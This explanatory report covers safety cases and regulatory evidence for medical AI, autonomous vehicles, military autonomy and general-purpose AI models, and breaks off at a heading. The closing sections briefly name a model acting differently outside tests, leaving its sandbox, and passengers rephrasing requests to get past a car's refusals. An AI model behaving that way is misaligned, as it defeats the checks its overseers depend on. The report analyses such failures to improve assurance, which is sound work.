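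A manufacturer can include the plan in a 510(k), a De Novo request for a new kind of device, or an application for premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission. For example, using the collapsed-lung model to look for pneumonia would need a new submission.

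The FDA approves a plan before the updated models exist, so it is accepting the claim that the protocol will stop updates that make the device worse. A company could support this claim by running the protocol on deliberately damaged models and counting how many it rejects.

If the protocol compares each update only with the previous version, small losses in sensitivity can add up. For example, if each update may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates could lower sensitivity from 93% to 83%. A reviewer should insist on a fixed minimum or a comparison with the version that the FDA originally authorised. The company also needs fresh test images from time to time to prevent leakage.

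### A sepsis alarm that failed in use

The best-known failure of a deployed medical model involves one that the FDA had not cleared. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, provided hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, relying largely on Epic's own evidence, which came from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

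Wong and colleagues checked the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

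The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63.

A later study from Michigan suggests why the original evidence looked better. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor first ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as an X-ray network can rely on chest drains. A test over the whole stay supports the claim that the model recognises patients with sepsis, but the hospitals needed evidence that it warns doctors before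 they know a patient has it.

Epic disputed the first study's findings. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That September the FDA published guidance under which software that gives time-critical alerts for conditions such as sepsis counts as a medical device. In April 2024 the FDA authorised a different AI sepsis tool, made by Prenosis. FDA review might not have caught the problem in Epic's model, because a reviewer would have had to ask at what point in the hospital stay a prediction counted as useful in the test.

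### The clinical safety case in the NHS

Britain comes closer than the United States to requiring an assurance case in medicine. Besides meeting medical device law, makers of health software for the NHS in England must follow a clinical safety standard called DCB0129. According to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), the standard requires the maker to keep a hazard log, which records each hazard, the measures that control it and the supporting evidence. The maker must also write a clinical safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep reviewing safety after release. A companion standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on the hospital that installs the software.

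For the collapsed-lung model, one hazard in the log would be that a patient waits too long because the model missed the collapse on a portable X-ray. The company might control this hazard by requiring a radiologist to read every unflagged image within an hour. The evidence would then include the hospital's reading times as well as the model's test results. If the night shift regularly takes three hours to read these images, the safety case fails even though the model has not changed.

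Neither standard defines how to present evidence about a model's reasoning or about drift. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, proposes adding the outputs of explanation methods at five points:

1. Rankings of the most influential features go into the hazard log, to reveal possible biases.
2. Explanations of individual predictions support the validation of the model.
3. Clinicians test whether they can understand and use the explanations.
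4. A summary of the findings goes into the safety case.
5. After release, the maker checks whether the explanations are changing over time.

This is practical because it adds no new documents and safety officers already know the existing ones. Gigiu calls the explanations corroborative and says they should complement performance, bias and safety testing. Elsewhere, the paper describes them as core safety evidence rather than supplementary. The first description is easier to defend because explanation methods often give conflicting results.

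The paper's only worked example is a simulated sepsis model. SHAP scores show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, so the team records a hazard that it may miss unusual cases. After the team retrains the model with additional data, the scores become more balanced, and the team adds the new explanations to the safety case. But the example does not report how many unusual cases the model missed before and after retraining. A safety officer should ask for those counts before closing the hazard entry, because the balanced scores support a claim about which features the model uses, not about how many patients it misses.

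Nobody has tested the proposal in a working NHS service. Gigiu suggests a trial in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and the NHS try out ways of assessing medical AI, and plans to build a prototype first. The paper's table of legal requirements places the EU AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale in Articles 61 and 62, but they begin at Article 72, so the table's article numbers should be checked before use.

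British device regulation may soon change more broadly. The *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published on 10 September by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), makes recommendations for a future framework under three headings: proportionate regulation over a product's whole life; responsibility and safe management across the health system; and trust, transparency and predictability. The doctors who chaired the Commission write that the public wants human oversight and clear accountability, and that they considered how every recommendation would affect everyone, not just the majority.

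These are recommendations, not law. For the collapsed-lung model, the emphasis on a product's whole life would increase the importance of monitoring records relative to tests before approval.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the collapsed-lung model has to satisfy both medical device law and the AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Four of them bear directly on diagnostic evidence:

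| Article | Requirement | Evidence for the collapsed-lung model | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Data sets are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Records of hospitals, patients, machines and labels | How representative is sufficient |
| 12, logging | The system automatically records events throughout its life | Model version, time, score and flag for each X-ray | How the maker learns about missed cases |
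| 13, transparency | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Instructions giving accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, results for specific groups | Which explanation method to use, if any |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | Both are at an appropriate level and stay consistent | Tests on new hospitals, noisy images and faulty inputs | The pass mark |

The Act sets no numerical limit for accuracy, so the maker has to propose one and justify it. The logs can show that the model flagged 4% of X-rays in March and 7% in June, but counting missed cases also requires the radiologists' findings.

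Under device law, software that informs diagnosis generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess the software and its evidence. A notified body is a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products before sale. The need for this assessment also makes the device high-risk under the AI Act. A maker can approve its own class I device, which is then not high-risk by this route.

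*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and contains the rules for combining the two assessments. The maker follows the device procedure, during which the notified body checks the AI requirements and the quality management system. The notified body can examine the training and test data. If the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out its own, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model. With these powers, it could find problems that a written report leaves out, such as chest drains in most of the positive test images.

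Some other product laws let a maker assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards, European standards that the Commission has formally accepted. Under the amended Act, a maker may use this option for a high-risk AI product only if such standards, or official common specifications, also cover all the AI requirements. Makers also do their own assessments for most of the high-risk systems listed by use in Annex III, such as software that screens job applicants, but a notified body must assess some biometric systems.

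Notified bodies must show that they have the right skills. The Omnibus adds a list of codes for this purpose, one set for types of product and another for types of technology. A body that wants to assess the collapsed-lung model would need the code for medical devices and the one for AI that processes images and video. Existing device bodies that meet certain conditions can assess AI systems in the meantime, but they must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

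### Dates and older devices

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates now in force:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device and other product laws already give equal protection, so that duplicate AI requirements can be limited |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III |
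| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply |

If the company sells its first collapsed-lung system in Europe before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030. The exemption prevents useful devices from being withdrawn suddenly, but it gives the company a reason to put off retraining the system, even if an update would fix the weakness on portable X-rays.

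The Act has a narrower version of the American change control plan. When a system keeps learning after sale, changes do not count as a substantial modification, and so do not require a new assessment, if the maker set them out in advance and the first assessment covered them.

### The state of the standards

If a maker follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks that each standard accurately reflects the Act.

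Only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, has passed this step. It has given makers this benefit since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations that wrote it, present it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as a clearer route to meeting Article 17 of the Act. The standard covers how a company organises, controls and documents its work. A certificate under it supports the claim that the company has a sound process, but is not evidence of how many collapsed lungs the model finds.

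The other standards are still in development, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reported in an update of October 2026, after the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Three drafts went out for comment in May 2026:

- Risk management, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).
- Cybersecurity, in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, with publication planned for January 2027.
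- Logging, in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, with publication planned for May 2027.

If the logging standard appears on time, device makers will have 14 months to apply it, minus the time the Commission takes to review it.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the public comment stage goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this arrangement exceptional and temporary. The two bodies deal with the comments in the next version, so a valid technical objection may leave the first version unchanged. That version could still give makers a presumption of conformity, and the Commission's review is then the main remaining check. Outsiders may also struggle to see how the committees reach their decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency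 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address this.

### Whether devices will stay under the Act

Medical devices may soon leave the main part of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December, would simplify device law and change the Act's list of product laws. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that the proposal would move devices from Section A of that list to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, so the EU has to write them into each sector's law. Section B already covers aviation, and the Omnibus moved machinery there in July 2026.

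The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. Parliament must also agree the reform with the member states. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, welcomes parts of the reform in *Medizinprodukte* but warns that the member states' version would reduce independent checks. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for AI devices because a notified body may be the only outsider who can examine the test data.

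A single set of rules could spare the company duplicate paperwork, but the company would still need most of the same evidence, including representative X-rays, results for patients without chest drains and a way to find missed cases after release. The move could change whether the law clearly requires that evidence, because device law would need its own AI requirements by August 2028, when the present ones would have applied.

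## Staged approval of autonomous vehicles, civil and military

Authorities rarely have enough evidence to approve an autonomous vehicle to drive everywhere. They can instead allow a few vehicles in a limited operating domain, watch the results, and widen the permission as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a city lets ten driverless shuttles run in one district by day, at up to 40 km/h. After a million miles without an injury, the city can use the 3/p rule to claim, with 95% confidence, that the injury rate is below three per million miles. If it allows another million miles under the same conditions, it should expect fewer than three injuries. Each stage limits the harm the vehicles could do before the city learns more.

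A vehicle's driving record is much weaker evidence of safety in conditions the record doesn't cover. A million miles of daytime driving show little about driving at night, when cameras capture less detail and more pedestrians are drunk. To extend operation into the night, the operator needs other evidence, such as simulation, track tests and night drives with a safety driver. An authority should therefore ask whether each proposed stage adds more of the same driving or a different kind.

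### How the road standards divide the work

Carmakers use several standards to build the argument for each stage. ISO 26262, an older one, covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor. Three newer documents also cover what can go wrong when every part works as designed. The table applies them to a car that misses pedestrians when the sun is low.

| Document | What it covers | What developers do about the low sun |
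|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from the limits of a function, or from foreseeable misuse | Identify low sun as a trigger and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of the AI parts of a vehicle | Set requirements for low-sun images and the miss rate, then argue that the data and model meet them |
| UL 4600 (2020, since revised) | The safety case for the whole autonomous product | Put the hazard, the evidence and its weak points into one case for independent assessment |

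ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers fix the known hazardous scenarios or exclude them from the operating domain, and use road drives and simulation to search for unknown ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that this approach fits the problem of rare inputs unlike the training data. For example, SMIRK rejected the construction worker although no part of the system was broken.

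Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so developers can only argue that testing now finds few new ones. If 100,000 test miles revealed 20 new hazardous scenarios and the next 100,000 revealed two, few common ones probably remain undiscovered on those roads. That claim would be weaker if the vehicles moved to a city with trams, where they could meet hazards that the earlier testing did not cover.

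UL 4600 lists what a safety case must address, including matters that engineers may forget, such as maintenance. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no road test, so it can be used for any technology. However, two companies could both follow it and reach quite different levels of safety.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved international rules for self-driving vehicles, in two versions. The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating such a regulation into its own rules, but may give written notice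 that it cannot.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do, which would take at least 13 of the 62 parties reported in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the parties voted on the rules in June, all in favour, so the regulation will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027.

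The rules cover systems that do all the driving within their operating domain, even if a person must take over when asked. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer's main task is to produce a safety case showing that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The table lists the main kinds of evidence.

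| Evidence | Claim it can support | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | The company has a sound process for finding and reducing risks, and follows it | Engineers released an update without the required review |
| Simulation | The system handles the simulated scenarios | Track runs of the same scenarios end differently |
| Track tests | The real vehicle handles staged hazards | It fails after a small change in the hazard's timing |
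| Road tests | It copes with ordinary traffic in the area | The test routes avoided the difficult junctions |
| In-service monitoring and reports | Real use matches the assumptions in the safety case | Incidents occur that the company did not detect or report |

The vehicle must also record safety-related data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the draft of the global version, authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests instead of accepting the manufacturer's file as submitted.

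The rules contain no numerical performance limits. According to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on pass/fail tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers in the United States, supported the global version but argued that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful human driver". It also objected that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many are enough.

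These objections are fair, but a number chosen too early could be worse. A limit on crashes per mile, for example, would favour an operator that stays on easy roads. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) cites a method for defining competent driving, in which expert assessors rate people as they drive. This method could produce a usable standard for everyday behaviour such as keeping a safe distance, but it would show less about emergencies, because few occur while an assessor is in the car.

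Carmakers also dislike the draft's absolute rule that the system's driving "shall not cause" a collision. No amount of testing could confirm that a system meets this rule, though one crash could show that it doesn't. Manufacturers will need to break the rule down into claims they can test, such as a maximum rate of late braking in each kind of scenario.

A more serious problem is that authorities may apply the rules differently. In September 2026 the United Kingdom reported that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment instructions, and that some instructions matched no requirement, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. Mutual recognition makes such differences matter more, because a manufacturer could seek approval from the least demanding authority and then sell the car in the other countries. A workshop on implementing the rules first met on 15 October and will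 work on shared interpretations.

The Alliance goes further and argues that no country has the expertise to assess these safety cases as thoroughly as the rules call for. Its members would benefit from lighter review, but the concern is believable, since even SMIRK's small safety case contained a discrepancy that was easy to miss.

The draft also required an independent review of the safety case but did not make clear whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow reviewers from a separate part of the same company. An internal reviewer may understand the system better but has the same employer as the people who want to launch it. An authority could accept an internal review for a small extension of operating hours and require an external one for a new city or a new model.

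### What happens after approval

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must report safety-relevant events to the authority. The Alliance considers the draft's thresholds too low, because they could cover a minor bump after which somebody seeks a bandage at a pharmacy. But minor events reveal a change in safety sooner than deaths do, especially if every company counts them the same way.

Near misses could provide even earlier warnings. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of two indicators on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. The records come from SHRP2, an American study of people driving their own cars. An automated car may follow more closely because it reacts faster, or crash in ways unrelated to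 following distance, so operators would have to revalidate the indicators on their own fleets.

The European Union already has rules for fully automated vehicles that write the stages into law. The text on EUR-Lex limits approval to three uses: driving within a predefined area, driving a fixed route between two points, and automated parking in set facilities. A manufacturer therefore cannot use these rules to seek approval for a car that drives itself everywhere.

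The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The agency also requires companies to report certain crashes. Some states grant permission in stages. In California, for example, a company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, test without one and offer the service to the public.

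California's handling of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how staged approval can fail. On 10 August 2023 the state allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet during an attempt to pull over. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The state suspended the driverless permits on 24 October.

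Stopping and then pulling over is sensible after many collisions, so a good crash rate would not have revealed this hazard, though a safety case could have listed it. The draft UN rules require the vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs otherwise.

The Cruise case also exposed a weakness in field reporting. In a 2024 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted sending NHTSA a false report that omitted the dragging. Staged approval depends on the authority learning about problems, and the operator usually knows about them first. Authorities can rely less on the operator's account by requiring raw recordings as well as written reports.

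### Waymo's record

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has published the method behind its safety case but not the full case with its evidence, so outsiders have to judge the service mainly by its record on the road. One of the more useful studies, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024) by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

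| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even with only two injury claims. If injury claims arise independently, the 95% confidence interval for a count of two extends to about 7.2. Even 7.2 claims would be 72% below the human benchmark.

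Staff from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re wrote the study together, so it was not an independent audit. But people decide for themselves whether to make a claim, so Waymo has less influence over the claims data than over its own incident reports. Claims measure liability as well as harm, so crashes for which Waymo was not responsible may be missing. Some people may also have claimed after the study ended.

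The record supports a claim about injuries and damage on the roads where Waymo drove, with the software it used at the time. It cannot show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who would have caused only about 0.3 deaths over that distance at the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

A fleet with a good claims record can also have a specific, dangerous weakness. By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. At least five came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a software recall.

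No child was hurt, so these events would not appear in the injury claims. The evidence came from the school district, which had its own reasons to watch for this behaviour. To detect such weaknesses itself, an operator should measure compliance with each important traffic rule separately. It should also keep a failed fix on record as a defeater until both tests and new field data show that the problem is gone.

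### A safety case for a car that follows instructions

Waymo's record is for a service that chooses its own manoeuvres. Yu and colleagues tried RAISE on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that also takes instructions from passengers. Their safety case claims that SimLingo is "sufficiently safe" in the CARLA driving simulator.

The researchers started with a hazard analysis of five functions: processing camera information, reaching the destination, commenting on the driving, aligning the actions, and rejecting dangerous instructions. For each situation, they rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be if a function failed. They then added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a suitable instruction.

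This addition is useful because conventional hazard analysis covers only things that go wrong. But the team left the safe events out of the risk ratings because it considered them non-hazardous. This leaves a gap, since an instruction to overtake may be safe when the passenger gives it and dangerous three seconds later. The car would have to reassess the instruction throughout the manoeuvre.

The lowest-level claims in the argument say that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions in situations such as junctions and reversing, but the paper reports no new tests of how often it does. Good results in CARLA's driving tests would support a claim that the model can complete a route, which is different from a claim that it refuses to reverse towards a pedestrian.

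The missing test would be fairly simple to design. By the 3/p rule, 300 independent dangerous instructions with none accepted would support a claim that the model accepts less than 1% of such instructions. To make that claim for each of the nine situations, the team would need 2,700 instructions. They would also need a similar set of safe instructions to check that the car does not refuse everything. Each instruction would need several phrasings, because a model might reject "reverse now" and accept "back up a little".

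Even then, the results would apply only to the kinds of instruction the testers had chosen. Yu and colleagues defer ambiguous instructions, deliberately misleading instructions and conflicts between the model's inputs to future work. A passenger who wants to get past a refusal will keep rephrasing, so an average over ordinary requests would underestimate the risk that a rephrased request succeeds. Until such evidence exists, the case is best read as a plan for what to test.

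Regulators face a related problem with end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group work out whether such systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, these systems offer limited insight into their decisions, produce results that are hard to reproduce, and make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident. If investigators cannot find the cause, they cannot tell which part of the operating domain to close while the company fixes the fault.

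### Military testing, task by task

Armed forces cannot define an operating domain as neatly as a robotaxi company can, because an enemy may try to push a vehicle outside it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) collects American methods for testing autonomous systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. It offers non-binding advice to government test teams. It covers systems that act physically in the world, whether their behaviour comes from machine learning or complex rules, and excludes software that only advises people.

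The guidebook recommends breaking the mission and the system into parts, testing repeatedly and accumulating evidence as the system matures. It includes assurance cases and what the military calls live, virtual and constructive testing. Live tests use real people and real equipment, virtual tests use real people and simulated equipment, and constructive tests simulate both.

A hypothetical uncrewed supply truck stops in front of tall grass during a test. The testers can see that it stopped, but not why. A sensor may have reported a solid object, the software may have misclassified the grass as a wall, or the planner may have found no route around it, and each fault needs a different repair.

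The guidebook recommends cognitive instrumentation, which means recording the system's internal state during a test. The military often describes decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For the truck, testers would record the sensor readings, the objects it identified, the routes it considered and the one it chose. They could then find the step in the loop where the error entered. The records can also reveal a lucky success, for example if the truck avoids a ditch only because it misclassified the ditch as a parked car.

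This evidence is valid only if the recorded values determine what the truck does. That is easy to defend when separate programs pass each other a list of objects and a planned route. In an end-to-end network, the internal state may be millions of numbers without agreed meanings. Testers would then need explanation methods to interpret the numbers, and would have to show that the explanations accurately reflect how the network works. Recording can also slow the software down, so testers should repeat some tests with recording switched off.

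The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, the approach behind the Simplex architecture. It lets testers try an immature model outdoors with less danger, because a safeguard can, for example, stop the truck if it approaches the edge of the test range. Testers must count the safeguard's interventions as results. If it intervenes on 12 of 100 missions, the missions support a claim about the truck with its safeguard and are evidence against removing the safeguard.

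A safe fallback is harder to choose in war. A robotaxi can usually stop, but a supply truck that stops on an exposed road becomes a target. Developers have to argue that the fallback is safe in each setting where they intend to use it.

Task-based certification is the military version of staged approval. Instead of declaring the truck safe in general, an authority approves particular tasks under particular conditions. An invented set of permissions might look like this:

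| Task | Marked road by day | Marked road at night | Open country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a crewed vehicle | Approved | Approved with a remote supervisor | Tests only |
| Drive a known route alone | Approved with a remote supervisor | Tests only | Not allowed |
| Choose its own route | Tests only | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Each cell is a separate claim and needs its own evidence. A failure at night can rule out night use without preventing use by day. But approving each task separately does not establish that the truck will complete a whole mission. If a mission consists of ten tasks in a row, each with an independent 99% chance of success, the truck completes the mission only about 90% of the time. Tasks can also interfere with each other. For example, if the vehicle ahead swerves around an obstacle, the truck must choose between following it and keeping to the road. The guidebook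 therefore treats mission-based testing as a separate method.

Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, proposed an earlier form of this idea in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016). They suggested licensing autonomous systems much as people are licensed. A new pilot, for instance, may fly only certain aircraft, and only in good weather, and earns further permissions with training and experience. This approach suits a system that keeps adapting, because a single examination would soon be out of date.

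An examiner can reasonably assume that a learner driver who stops for one cyclist will stop for another in a different coat, but cannot assume this of a learned model, as the example of SMIRK and the construction worker showed. A machine's licence therefore needs more varied tests and narrower conditions than a person's. It should also lapse, at least in part, when the developers retrain the model.

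### Who accepts the military risk

The guidebook acknowledges that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Someone must still accept the remaining risk. Under the department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and the accompanying acquisition rules, the manager of the programme buying the system can accept low and medium risks. More senior acquisition officials accept serious and high risks, after representatives of the future users have agreed.

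The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It also requires realistic testing, and retesting if machine learning changes how a system operates.

The same department tests, buys and approves the system, and it wants the system to work and may want it soon. A programme manager who has promised a delivery date has a reason to rate a risk as medium instead of serious, because that keeps the decision at a lower level. The strongest safeguard inside the department is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the armed services and reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46.

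Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the department bears many of the consequences, because its own soldiers work beside these vehicles, and that an outside body might not know enough to judge how a truck should behave under fire. These are good reasons to involve soldiers and military experts, but the buyer does not have to be the one who accepts the risk. The department could give that decision to an official who is not responsible for the schedule.

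### Independence, secrecy and field data compared

| | Roads | US armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A separate authority approves the vehicle under the UN regulation, but in the United States the manufacturer certifies it | Government teams test contractors' systems, and officials of the same department approve them |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets keep most safety cases private | Classification adds a further barrier |
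| Field data | Fleets drive many miles, but the company holds most of the records | The department can collect every record, but has fewer vehicles, and exercises differ from combat |
| Who is exposed | Passengers and members of the public | Soldiers, and civilians near the fighting |

Secrecy makes independent review more valuable in both civil and military settings. The European Transport Safety Council notes in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that aviation, rail and shipping have dedicated EU safety agencies, but road transport does not. It wants a similar agency for roads to investigate serious collisions involving automated and assisted driving and publish its findings.

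Carmakers reply that safety cases contain years of proprietary work, and that American litigants could use the documents against them in court. The Alliance itself suggests a compromise: authorities would see the full file under confidentiality agreements, and the public would see a redacted version. To be useful, the public version would need to include the claims, the operating domain, the test results and the known weaknesses. Companies could still keep the model's design secret.

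The armed forces have a better reason for secrecy, because an enemy who knows that a truck mistakes smoke for a wall can stop it with smoke. A published list of defeaters would therefore be dangerous. This justifies withholding the evidence from the public, but not from cleared reviewers in another part of government, who could examine it without revealing it.

Another criticism of staged approval on public roads is that it makes people part of an experiment without their consent. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, calls operational experience the true test of these vehicles. The best reply to the criticism is that some risks cannot be found any other way, and that a small first stage exposes fewer people than a general launch. This reply holds only if the authority is willing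 to reverse a stage. The authority should decide before each extension which results would end it, because a company with thousands of paying customers will find it much easier to argue for another software update instead of a reversal.

A robotaxi's surroundings change slowly and mostly not in response to the robotaxi, so last year's record is a fair guide to this year. Military field data are a less reliable guide because an enemy studies how an autonomous vehicle behaves and changes tactics to defeat it. In peacetime, a hundred successful supply runs may support a claim about the next run on the same road, but in war each run gives the enemy another chance to learn the vehicle's habits. Adversarial testing, in which a team plays the enemy, can replace part of the missing evidence, provided the team is free to invent attacks the developers did not expect.

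## Safety arguments for general-purpose AI models

An army can approve a supply truck one task at a time because it can list the truck's tasks, but nobody can list all the tasks of a general-purpose AI model such as Anthropic's Claude. People use the same model to summarise contracts, discuss symptoms and write software, and it can also run for hours as an agent, carrying out a task on a computer with little supervision. The model has no fixed operating domain or known operational profile, so developers have no population from which to draw a random test sample.

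*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways the usual method fails for these models. Developers train a language model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and then test it to find out what it can do. A hazard list written before training is therefore incomplete, and users may discover new abilities after release. When a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice.

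There is also often no ground truth, meaning no agreed correct answer. Lee and colleagues' case study is a government system that evaluates tenders. If two experienced officials rank the same bids differently, a test can't establish which ranking the system should have produced. The developers may have to argue that the system does no worse than the officials, even though nobody has measured the officials' error rate.

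### Types of claim, argument and evidence

Lee and colleagues sort the contents of AI safety cases into three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The categories can overlap. The examples below are invented and involve a model that works as a software agent.

| Part of the case | Type | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based | The model reports its work honestly |
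| Claim | Constraint-based | The agent stays inside its sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer |
| Claim | Capability-based | The model cannot carry out a major cyberattack alone |
| Argument | Demonstrative | It failed every realistic attack exercise, so it lacks the skill |
| Argument | Comparative | It helps attackers no more than models already on sale |
| Argument | Causal or explanatory | It lacks the skill because the training data left out the necessary knowledge |
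| Argument | Risk-based | Attempts are rare and monitors stop most of them, so the expected harm is low |
| Argument | Normative | The developer's precautions meet an accepted standard |

| Evidence family | Illustration | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Test scores and simulated attacks | The model behaves differently outside tests |
| Mechanistic | Measurements of the network's internal values | Changing those values does not affect the behaviour |
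| Comparative | Results beside those of an older model | The older model was also unsafe |
| Expert-driven | A panel's estimate of the risk | Equally qualified experts disagree |
| Formal methods | A proof that the sandbox blocks internet access | Somebody configured the real sandbox differently |
| Operational or field data | Logs of the agent's work | Some of the work was never logged |
| Model-based | A calculation of expected harm | The calculation omits a route to harm |

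Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability are especially useful while they remain true. If a model can't carry out a major cyberattack, an assessor doesn't need to establish whether it would try. But the claim may not hold for the next model, and it assumes that the testers brought out everything the current model can do.

### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

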